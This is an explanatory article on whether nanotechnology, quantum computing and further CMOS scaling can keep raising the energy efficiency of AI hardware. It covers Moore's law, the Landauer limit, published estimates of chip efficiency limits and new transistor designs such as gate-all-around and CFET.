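# Nanotechnology, quantum computing and the future capability of AI

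## Why are nanotechnology and quantum computing expected to follow today's chips?

Inventors, investors and technology writers have long named nanotechnology and quantum computing as successors to the silicon chip. Nanotechnology is the engineering of structures from a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) to about a hundred nanometres across. Quantum computing uses the quantum states of small physical systems, such as single ions or superconducting circuits, to perform computations. Both became popular candidates around 2000, when engineers could already foresee silicon's physical limits. The growth of AI has renewed interest in them, because training AI systems now takes enough electricity to strain power grids.

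Better nanoscale devices could make every kind of computation cheaper, while a quantum computer would solve only certain problems faster. The case for expecting either starts with the history of ordinary chips.

### Transistors and their trends

A bit is a unit of information with two possible values, 0 and 1. A chip represents bits as voltages and changes them with transistors, which are electrical switches. The voltage on one terminal of a transistor, the gate, controls whether current can flow through a channel between two others. Almost all processors today use a silicon technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). CMOS circuits pair two types of transistor so that one is off whenever the other is on. As a result, they draw most of their current when they switch.

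AI systems spend most of their running time multiplying and adding numbers. This work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication or addition. Energy efficiency is the number of FLOP per joule. This figure means little without the number of bits per operation, because arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy. The H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware and models.

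The best-known trend in chips is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) points out that Moore never stated the popular version, in which computing performance doubles every 18 months. It also cites Ethan Mollick's argument that the law was partly self-fulfilling, because engineers used it as the target for their rate of improvement. The law describes what the industry achieved, and physics does not guarantee it.

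In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why smaller transistors were also better. The power that a switching circuit uses is roughly proportional to C × V² × F, where C is the capacitance (the charge each switching event moves at a given voltage), V is the voltage and F is the number of switching events per second. Suppose engineers shrink every length in a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of 2, while the smaller device can switch 1.4 times as fast, so the power per transistor halves. Its area also halves, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without giving off more heat.

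Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it ended when they could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size. If a transistor's operating voltage is too low, it does not switch off properly and current leaks through it. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per unit of area. Most accounts date the end to about 2005, when processor clock speeds stopped climbing. Chip designers then used the additional transistors to build more processing units that work in parallel.

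The effect shows in a third trend, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Koomey and colleagues combined performance records with measurements of electrical power for computers from 1946 onwards, and found that computations per kilowatt-hour at full load had doubled every 1.57 years up to 2009. Koomey later looked separately at the data after 2000 and found a doubling time of 2.6 years. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling, which he places at "2000 or so", somewhat before the usual date. Over a decade, the old rate multiplies efficiency by about 80 and the new one by about 14.

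AI chips have done a little better than that. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI hardware improves by 40% a year, doubling every two years. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers have had to make up the difference with more chips, longer training runs and more electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year. Any technology that matched or beat the old rate of hardware improvement would therefore matter a great deal to AI developers.

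### Kurzweil's five paradigms

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most influential argument that a successor to today's chips will come. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The time this number took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and then to about one year by 2001.

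Moore's law covers only the last stretch of that curve. Kurzweil divides the century into five paradigms, or basic methods of building a computer. The first was the electromechanical calculator, which the United States used for its 1890 census. Next came relay machines, one of which British codebreakers used against German ciphers. Vacuum tubes followed (a tube computer predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS), then separate transistors, then integrated circuits. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then steeply, then levelling off as the method reaches its limits. Kurzweil argues that when one levels off, pressure to find a replacement grows, research money moves to the search, and the next S-curve takes over, so that together the S-curves form a continuing exponential.

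He supports this with a short model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

The solution is exponential growth. He then lets the spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = c₂NV, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. The model reproduces the upward bend in his chart, but only because he assumes that knowledge turns into computing power at a constant rate forever. The equations contain no physical limit and no paradigms, so they describe how growth would look if a new method always arrived when an old one failed, but cannot show that one does.

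Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth paradigm. He observed that chips are flat, while the brain gets its power from slow parts connected in three dimensions. His favourite material was the carbon nanotube, a cylinder of carbon atoms about ten atoms wide, and he expected a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry to have a million times the power of a human brain. His other candidates included three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing.

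The venture capitalist Jurvetson (2004), in *Transcending Moore's Law with Molecular Electronics and Nanotechnology*, called molecular electronics, which uses molecules or nanotubes as switches, the main contender to replace silicon. His firm had invested in Nantero, a maker of nanotube memory, and D-Wave, a quantum computing company, so he had a financial interest in the forecast. He offered the brain as proof that far better hardware is possible, estimating that it uses 100 million times less power per calculation than the best processors of the day. That comparison is evidence about what physics allows, but it doesn't indicate when anyone will build such hardware.

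### How the dates fared

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that "Moore's Law will die a dignified death no later than the year 2019", by which time transistor features would be a few atoms wide. Jurvetson reported that Moore expected CMOS to reach its limits in 2017. Kurzweil (2006) later told an audience that the expected date had moved from 2002, in the first predictions, to 2022, according to Intel's engineers.

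Whether Moore's law has ended by late 2026 depends on the definition. In an undated announcement for a conference session with its chief technology officer, Michael Kagan, NVIDIA treats the law as over, though it sells the specialised processors that it recommends as the remedy. Manufacturers still plan denser chips, including a generation labelled "1 nm" for about 2027, although these labels stopped matching the size of any part of the transistor long ago. The doubling has become slower and more expensive, but there was no single year in which it stopped. Kurzweil was roughly right that the easy gains would be gone by 2020, though the greatest loss, the end of Dennard scaling, came well before then.

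In a passage of *The Singularity Is Near* titled "Nanotubes Are Still the Best Bet", Kurzweil (2005) described nanotube devices 500 times smaller than silicon transistors, running at trillions of operations per second. Kurzweil (2007) expected a nanotube circuit on the market the following year. Ten years later nanotube circuits were still research devices. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three-dimensional* (2017) describes one that identified gases. Its top layer of nanotube transistors acted as sensors, a layer of memory cells beneath them stored the signals, and a further million nanotube transistors below that ran a machine-learning algorithm on the data. Conventional silicon CMOS at the bottom connected the chip to the outside world. In IEEE Spectrum's *How We'll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*, engineers who had built a nanotube computer argued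 that existing chip factories could produce such circuits. As of late 2026 no nanotube processor competes with silicon on the market.

*Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016) updated Kurzweil's chart, and the seven newest points were all NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs carry out many simple calculations in parallel and suit neural networks better than general-purpose processors do. Computation per dollar therefore kept rising after clock speeds stalled, as Kurzweil had predicted, but it did so through a new arrangement of the same kind of silicon transistors.

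Computing power per dollar did not rise as fast as he had said. His model predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. The AI chips sold in early 2023 delivered about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, or 5.6 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Even on the generous assumption that each bit-operation counts as a full calculation, they fell short by a factor of about 36. Inflation since 2001 accounts for perhaps a factor of two of that. By the end of 2025 the shortfall was a factor of about 14, and at the growth rate that Epoch AI measured, 49% a year, it would close around 2032.

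### Does a succession of technologies promise another?

The history of computing gives Kurzweil's argument some support. Koomey and colleagues found that from 1959 to 1961, when transistor computers were sold alongside older tube machines, the most efficient computers on sale were about 100 times as efficient as the least efficient. The basic technology of computing has changed more than once, and such a change can bring a very large gain in a few years.

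On the same chart, Kurzweil counts at least four times that one computing paradigm replaced another and Jurvetson counts five, which suggests that the boundaries between paradigms are partly a matter of judgment. Four or five cases would be weak evidence for a law, and these include only technologies that succeeded. A historian who works backwards from today's computers will miss the technologies that failed to take over, because they left no famous machines to plot.

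The pace was also less regular than the theory requires. In the energy data, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the tube era, faster during the change to transistors, and more slowly while computers used separate transistors. It slowed again after 2000, and no new kind of switch arrived to restore the pace. Much of the progress also happened within a paradigm, as designers made tubes smaller and cut their currents, then later did the same with transistors. Jurvetson noted that by 2004 Intel's insulating layer under the gate was 1.2 nanometres thick, and he found it hard to imagine many more doublings. Intel changed the insulating material and kept using silicon.

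Kurzweil's own account of how transistors replaced vacuum tubes, the best-documented takeover, suggests that a better test of a new technology is whether it already has a commercial use outside computing. In a talk published by the online magazine Edge, he recalled that when vacuum tubes could shrink no further, transistors were already in commercial use in radios and other small applications. Transistors therefore had customers and factories before they were needed for computing. Nanotubes had reached laboratory prototypes in 2001 and, on the evidence above, had advanced little further by 2017. A technology without paying customers in another market has to compete from the start with an industry that has spent decades and enormous sums perfecting silicon.

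Manufacturers now stack memory chips and build transistors that stand up from the surface. Three-dimensional silicon was on Kurzweil's list in 2001, so a defender can fairly count this in the forecast's favor. But if the forecast comes true whichever technology succeeds, including an improved version of today's chips, it gives little reason to expect any particular one, and the size of the gain depends on which one it is.

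The LessWrong post *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* compares two projections from 2023. Ordinary exponential growth makes computation about 10 times cheaper by 2030, while Kurzweil's accelerating curve, which depends on a new paradigm, makes it about 1,000 times cheaper. The larger gain would require performance per dollar to grow about 2.7-fold every year. Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year would give a factor of 16 over seven years, so the data so far follow the ordinary exponential curve, which does not require a new paradigm.

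History therefore shows that a technology can be replaced and that money moves to its rivals when it is failing, but not that a rival will be ready on time. That depends on the particular devices and on how much further silicon can improve before it reaches physical limits such as the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released when a computer erases a bit.

### Two meanings of nanotechnology

The confusion about dates comes partly from the word "nanotechnology", which people use for two very different things. The common definition, which Jurvetson also gives, is the control of matter at scales of 1 to 100 nanometres. Under that definition, nanotechnology is an established industry, and every advanced processor is a product of it. Factories print and etch billions of nanometre-scale features without choosing where any individual atom goes.

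The other meaning of nanotechnology is atomically precise manufacturing, which is building products with every atom in a chosen place. Older texts call it molecular nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing. Researchers can do something like it on a very small scale in the laboratory. IBM scientists once spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose fine tip can push single atoms across a surface. In 2002 an IBM group arranged carbon monoxide molecules on copper into a working logic circuit, which Jurvetson says was 260,000 times smaller than the equivalent on a chip of the time. No one manufactures useful products in this way, although Kurzweil promised in his 2005 book that machines in the 2020s would be able to make almost any object from cheap raw materials.

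Success at nanotechnology in the first sense is weak evidence that the second will succeed. A factory that makes transistors a few nanometres thick controls billions of atoms on average, while atomically precise manufacturing would have to control each one, quickly and cheaply enough to make the product worth having. Nanotubes and self-assembling molecules fall between the two. Their parts are molecules with a definite structure, but chemistry and chance largely determine where they end up on the chip. Jurvetson used the word more broadly still, to include quantum computing, because it too exploits effects that appear at very small scales. That grouping is unhelpful for forecasting computing power, since a quantum computer does a different kind of work.

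### Qubits

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, is a device with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1, that can also be in a superposition, a combination of both. Physicists write its state as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the amplitudes a and b are generally complex numbers that satisfy |a|² + |b|² = 1. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. A measurement returns 0 with probability |a|² or 1 with probability |b|², so the two results are equally likely if the amplitudes are equal. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state it returned, and measuring again gives the same result.

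The possible advantage comes from using many qubits together. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so 50 qubits need about 10¹⁵ of them. A measurement at the end yields just one of these strings, picked at random, so a quantum computer would be no use if it only tried every answer at once, as popular accounts often suggest. But amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. To have a good chance of measuring a right answer, the steps of a quantum algorithm must make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

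Researchers know how to arrange this for certain problems whose mathematical structure allows it. For many others, they know no quantum method that beats an ordinary computer. A quantum machine would be the worse choice for those problems, because its individual operations are slower than a transistor circuit's and go wrong far more often. Correcting the errors takes many physical qubits for each protected, or logical, qubit. Quantum computing therefore fits poorly into Kurzweil's succession. His five paradigms all performed the same kinds of calculation, each more cheaply than the last, so it made sense to compare them by calculations per second per dollar. By that measure, a quantum computer would look worse than its predecessors even if it solved a problem that no ordinary computer could finish.

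## How far can ordinary chips improve before physics stops them?

The main limit on today's chips is heat. Almost all the energy a chip uses becomes heat, so engineers who want more computation from the same power supply and cooling system must get more FLOP from each joule. Physics sets an absolute minimum for the energy that certain steps require, and chips still use millions of times more. The minimum for a practical silicon chip is much closer to what chips use today, and estimates of the remaining improvement range from about tenfold to about a thousandfold.

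### The heat released by erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. His argument depends on entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. A system that is equally likely to be in any of W states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and reduces the entropy to zero.

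The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell has lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

Q/T ≥ k ln 2, so Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ J, so the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit. At this limit, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

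Ordinary logic circuits erase bits all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The other three possible inputs all give 0, so nobody can work out the inputs from a 0, and the information is lost once the circuit overwrites the inputs. Reversible computing would avoid the energy loss from erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backwards.

Experiments support the limit. Physicists in France and Germany first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012, and in 2016 another group flipped a magnetic bit with about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ J, 44% above the minimum. Erasing a bit at exactly the limit would take infinitely long, and faster erasure uses extra energy in inverse proportion to the time allowed. Cooling the chip doesn't help. At 4 K the limit is 75 times lower, but even an ideal refrigerator uses 74 joules to move each joule of heat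 from 4 K to room temperature, which brings the total back to the original figure.

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. The Margolus–Levitin theorem allows at most 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule of energy in the computer, and Bremermann's limit, which comes from a similar quantum argument, allows about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of its mass. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop", with all its mass-energy used for computation, could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Heat would limit any chip that engineers could build by known methods before these quantum limits did. A chip that gave off one kilowatt and worked at the Landauer limit would erase 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second, which is 27 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure.

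### Why a reliable switch needs much more energy

In a transistor, the gate voltage raises or lowers an energy barrier that electrons must cross to get through the channel. Electrons at room temperature vary randomly in energy, and the chance that one has enough to cross a barrier of height E is roughly exp(−E/kT). If the barrier were only kT ln 2 high, this chance would be one half, and the transistor would be useless as a switch.

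The required barrier height depends on how often a chip's transistors switch, because each switch can fail. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that an H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. Typically about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, which makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching events per second. If each fails with probability exp(−E/kT), the barrier must be about 44 kT high to keep errors down to one per second, and about 61 kT for one per year. These heights are 60 to 90 times the Landauer limit. Because the failure probability falls exponentially as the barrier rises, less than 50% more energy makes the chip tens of millions of times more reliable.

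Real transistors need more energy than this because they also have to carry a useful current. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, derive the minimum from the same exponential law. For the current in the "on" state to be r times the current in the "off" state, the voltage must be at least

V ≥ (kT/q) ln r,

where q is the charge of an electron. Each tenfold increase in the ratio takes about 60 millivolts at room temperature, so a ratio of 10,000 takes 240 millivolts, or about 9 kT for every electron in the channel. A logic gate also contains several channels, and it has to charge the wires and the gates of the transistors that it drives. Frank and Edwards put this overhead at a factor of 30 to 40. On the semiconductor industry's own roadmap, the energy of a typical logic signal stops falling at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J around 2030, which is 48,000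 kT.

### The energy of one operation

Ho and colleagues, who were researchers at Epoch AI, estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could become if its designers cared about nothing but energy. They add the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires between them:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

Q_S is the energy per transistor switch and N_T the number of switches per FLOP. In the wire term, C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average wire length, N the number of wires the chip charges per FLOP, and V the voltage. The calculation is for 4-bit numbers, the shortest that AI developers commonly use, and gives a range for each quantity.

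| Quantity | Most efficient case | Least efficient case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per FLOP, N_T | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wire, C_L | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Ho and colleagues put the energy per switch between 7 kT and 240 kT. They start from the Landauer limit and add one or two orders of magnitude for reliability. (They give the limit at 300 K as 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which omits the factor of ln 2, but this mistake is small compared with the range.) A 7 kT barrier would fail about once in 1,400 attempts, so the bottom of the range is hard to believe without heavy error correction. The middle of the range, about 42 kT, is close to the energy per switch an H100 would need to limit errors to a few per second.

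The estimate for the number of switches starts with a simple 4-bit multiplier built from 16 AND gates and 12 adders. It needs about 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues reduce to 300 because designers can usually save a few by laying out the circuit as a whole. If a tenth of them switch in each operation, the count is 30. The upper figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits and much more switching. Today's chips have a large overhead of this kind. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, the overhead is about tenfold.

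The wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per metre has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly. Better insulation between wires could reduce the capacitance by at most a factor of about four. The tenfold reduction in the most efficient case is therefore generous. Wire length depends on how closely engineers can pack transistors. Ho and colleagues infer about 240 nm of wire per switching transistor in an H100. This is about five times the spacing between transistor gates, which is 48 nm in the manufacturing process they use for comparison. The roadmap's projected spacing for 2037 is 38 nm, which gives the upper figure of 190 nm. The lower figure is based on a spacing of 2.5 nm, only a few atoms across.

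Voltage matters most because the formula squares it. Chips now run at about 0.7 V. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 V, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Studies of real circuits found that total energy was lowest near 0.2 V, because below that the circuit slows down and leaks current for longer during each operation. Some engineers think 0.5 V is the practical minimum. Ho and colleagues chose a range of 0.1 V to 0.6 V, which includes both values.

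At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J per FLOP. The uncertainty is very large, particularly for wires, where the listed values give anything from 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. (The range printed in the paper, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, is somewhat narrower.) Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and combined them, which gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits.

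They converted this limit to 16 bits to compare it with an H100, which has no 4-bit mode. The simplest way to multiply two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of bits, and a 16-bit operation should take 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. The limit at 16 bits is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². In a summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times, about one standard deviation on either side.

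Some of their simplifications put the limit higher than a working AI chip could reach. They consider only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leave out the energy needed to bring numbers to it. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² J, so fetching one 16-bit number uses as much energy as 110 operations on an H100. They also leave out leakage, which is reasonable at ordinary voltages. Across a chip with as many transistors as an H100, the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s would leak only about 0.01 W, compared with about 520 W for the older flat design, but leakage could matter again at 0.1 V.

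### How much room a 2026 chip has left

NVIDIA says its newest AI chip, Rubin, is in full production. The chip's June 2026 data sheet lists up to 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 4 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. The more prominent figure of 50 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so it is not comparable with the model.

The same document assumes 1,800 W per chip in its performance comparisons. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, NVIDIA has since raised the power rating to 2,300 W. NVIDIA gives a design power of 227 kW at the highest setting for a complete rack of 72 chips with their processors and networking. Dividing speed by power at each level gives the following gaps to the model's limit.

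| | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from Ho and colleagues, FLOP per joule | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Rubin at 1,800 W, FLOP per joule | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 9.7 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Gap at 1,800 W | 240 times | 120 times | 130 times |
| Gap at 2,300 W | 310 times | 150 times | 170 times |
| Gap for the whole rack | 420 times | 210 times | 230 times |

The gap for the chip alone is therefore still about 100 to 300 times. At 16 bits, Rubin performs at most 1.6 times as many FLOP per joule as the H100, which came out four years earlier. If efficiency had improved by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for leading AI hardware, Rubin would perform 3.8 times as many.

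Much of the recent progress has come from using shorter numbers. Rubin performs almost nine times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 16. This helps AI developers whose models tolerate the lower precision, but they cannot repeat the gain for long, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. The gain is also well below the factor of 16 in the model of the physical limit, so Rubin looks further from the limit at 4 bits than at 16.

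### Why the estimates disagree

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a much larger figure, estimating that chips could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude before reaching the Landauer limit. It is a self-described rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues reason that an 8-bit operation loses 8 bits because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one. They add a little for intermediate steps and round to 10 erasures per FLOP. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about three million times the 10¹³ they take as today's figure. Rubin's 8-bit efficiency almost exactly matches that 10¹³.

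This does not contradict the CMOS model. For chips of the present kind, Davidson and colleagues themselves use the 200-fold estimate, and they expect the rest to require some other technology. The two limits differ by a factor of about 30,000 at 8 bits, and most of it comes from two assumptions:

- In the middle of the range that Ho and colleagues use, a 4-bit operation takes 300 switches. Scaled up to 8 bits this becomes 1,200, or 120 times the 10 erasures in the Forethought estimate.
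- Each switch uses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, which is 60 times the Landauer limit, because it has to be reliable.

The energy of the wires and the spread of the random draws account for the remaining factor of about four.

The assumption of 10 erasures per operation is the weakest part of the Forethought estimate. An ordinary multiplier produces hundreds of intermediate bits and overwrites them all in the next operation. To erase only 10, a circuit would have to undo its intermediate steps without erasing them, which is a form of reversible computing. With 1,200 erasures per operation, and still no allowance for reliability or wires, today's chips are about 4.4 orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, rather than 6.5.

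Michael Frank, an American specialist in reversible computing, is far more pessimistic about conventional chips. In the 2023 talk, given while Frank was at Sandia National Laboratories, he and Edwards estimated that conventional CMOS is only about ten times away from the ultimate limit on its low-level energy efficiency. The industry roadmap includes about a twofold improvement, and they think perhaps another fourfold is possible before thermal noise becomes a problem. They conclude that efficiency could improve by 2 to 12 times, depending on how far engineers can lower the voltage.

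The disagreement with Ho and colleagues is mostly about the energy of a single switching event. Dividing an H100's 700 W by its 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching events per second gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, or some 12,000 kT, per event, including its share of the wiring. With mid-range values, the CMOS model gives only about 90 kT for a switch and its wire together. Frank and Edwards put the noise limit for a single channel near 27 kT, but a practical logic gate has several channels as well as the 30- to 40-fold overhead. They estimate that the whole gate still uses about 10,000 kT at the voltage that brings a channel down to 27 kT.

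So the 200-fold figure requires transistors and wires far smaller than any on the roadmap, while the tenfold figure assumes roughly the devices on it. The roadmap extends only to 2037 and lists what manufacturers expect to build, so it doesn't rule out smaller devices. Frank also has a professional interest in the conclusion, since a nearby limit on conventional chips strengthens the case for reversible ones. Still, the spacing of transistors has almost stopped shrinking, and wire capacitance has not improved in 15 years. Both trends support his estimate for at least the next decade.

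His tenfold limit applies only to devices, not to how designers arrange them. Frank and Edwards compare two American supercomputers that each led the world rankings, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Frontier performs about 42,000 times as many operations per joule. Better devices account for a factor of about 200, and better system design for a factor of 208. An AI chip could therefore improve more than tenfold even if its transistors did not, although designers have already removed much of the waste by specialising chips for neural networks.

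If energy per switch stops falling while manufacturers keep adding transistors, for example by stacking them in layers, chips become too hot to use fully. Frank and Edwards calculate that the roadmap's devices could raise computation per unit of chip area by 14.6 times by 2037, but that efficiency would only double. A chip the size of an H100 would then give off about 5,600 W instead of 700 W. To keep the power at 700 W, designers would have to slow the clock by a factor of about seven, losing most of the benefit of the extra transistors.

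Frank and Edwards also compare Rubin with the brain, which Jurvetson had used as proof that far better hardware is possible. They estimate that the brain uses about 29 × 10⁻¹⁵ J each time a synapse (a connection between two neurons) passes on a signal. Rubin uses about 100 × 10⁻¹⁵ J for an 8-bit operation, only three or four times as much. This comparison counts one synaptic signal as one operation, which may undervalue what a synapse does, and their figures for the brain are very rough. But if the two are equivalent, the brain is no longer evidence that hardware can become millions of times more efficient.

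If chips improve by 40% a year, they would reach a limit of tenfold improvement over 2023 around 2030, though better system design could postpone that date. At the same rate, the 130- to 240-fold improvement still possible beyond Rubin at 16 and 4 bits would last until the early 2040s.

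## What do new nanoscale transistors and materials add?

Manufacturers have planned their silicon transistors to the end of the 2020s. If they repeated the largest planned step for a decade, chips would perform about three times as many operations per joule. If efficiency instead grew 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI hardware, chips would perform 29 times as many after a decade. Processors made from carbon nanotubes or atomically thin materials are still laboratory chips with a few thousand transistors. Larger gains may come from placing memory on top of logic or doing arithmetic inside the memory, because AI chips spend much of their energy moving data.

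### From fins to sheets to stacks

A transistor's gate has to stop the current when the switch is off. In a flat transistor, the gate covers only the top of the channel. If the channel is very short, the voltage at the far end lowers the barrier that blocks the current, and some leaks through. In 2011, Intel addressed this with the FinFET, whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate covers three sides.

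The latest chips use gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a small stack of horizontal silicon sheets and the gate surrounds each one. Intel (2026) calls its version RibbonFET and describes it as the most significant change to the transistor since the FinFET. Surrounding the channel gives the gate better control of it, which reduces leakage at a given voltage. Designers can therefore lower the voltage, and switching energy falls with the square of the voltage. Intel reports that processors made with its new 18A technology run about 30% faster than FinFET designs at roughly 0.5 V. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's AI chips, adopted the same kind of transistor in N2, its "2 nm" technology.

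Manufacturers are also moving the power wires to the back of the chip, underneath the transistors. In older chips, electricity enters at the top and reaches the transistors through more than a dozen layers of wiring that also carry signals. The thin wires lose some of the voltage, so designers have to set the supply higher than the transistors need in case many of them switch at once. Back-side power delivery uses thicker wires and leaves the front free for signals. Intel says this reduces the worst voltage dips by as much as a factor of ten and makes blocks of circuitry up to 11% smaller. If this let a designer lower a 0.75 V supply to 0.70 V, switching energy would fall by 13%.

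TSMC's A16 technology is essentially N2P, an improved N2, with back-side power added, so comparing A16 with N2P roughly isolates the effect of this change. TSMC says A16 is 8–10% faster than N2P or uses 15–20% less power. Back-side power needs extra design work, and it removes most of the silicon beneath the transistors that used to spread their heat. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) that only makers of large, power-hungry AI chips currently want A16, and that NVIDIA is said to be the first customer.

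The next change is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Chips now place the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit, n-type and p-type, side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the pair takes up much less area. Engineers can build it in two ways:

- In a monolithic CFET, they pattern both transistors in one sequence of steps. The two line up automatically, but the manufacturer has to etch and fill very tall, narrow structures.
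- In a sequential CFET, they make the two types in separate layers and bond the layers together, which requires extremely accurate alignment.

The Belgian research centre imec develops chip technology with most of the large manufacturers. In imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, the monolithic version arrives with a generation called A7. The "A" stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A7 means "0.7 nm", though again only as a label. The stacked transistors that Samsung presented in June 2026 have gates 42 nm apart, according to the Japanese processor columnist Ohara (大原, 2026), in *Samsungが次世代CFETの試作に成功！*

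IBM has publicly reported the most progress. In June 2026 it announced a chip with nearly 100 billion stacked transistors in an area the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the "2 nm" chip it showed in 2021. IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than the 2021 chip. The Next Web (2026) notes that these projections are based on research results and that no chip would have both gains at once. According to Ohara's *IBMが0.7nmチップの製造に成功！* (2026), IBM has made the wafers but has not yet confirmed that they perform as described. TSMC has built and tested a much smaller circuit, a working memory cell made of CFETs.

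### What a decade of planned steps yields

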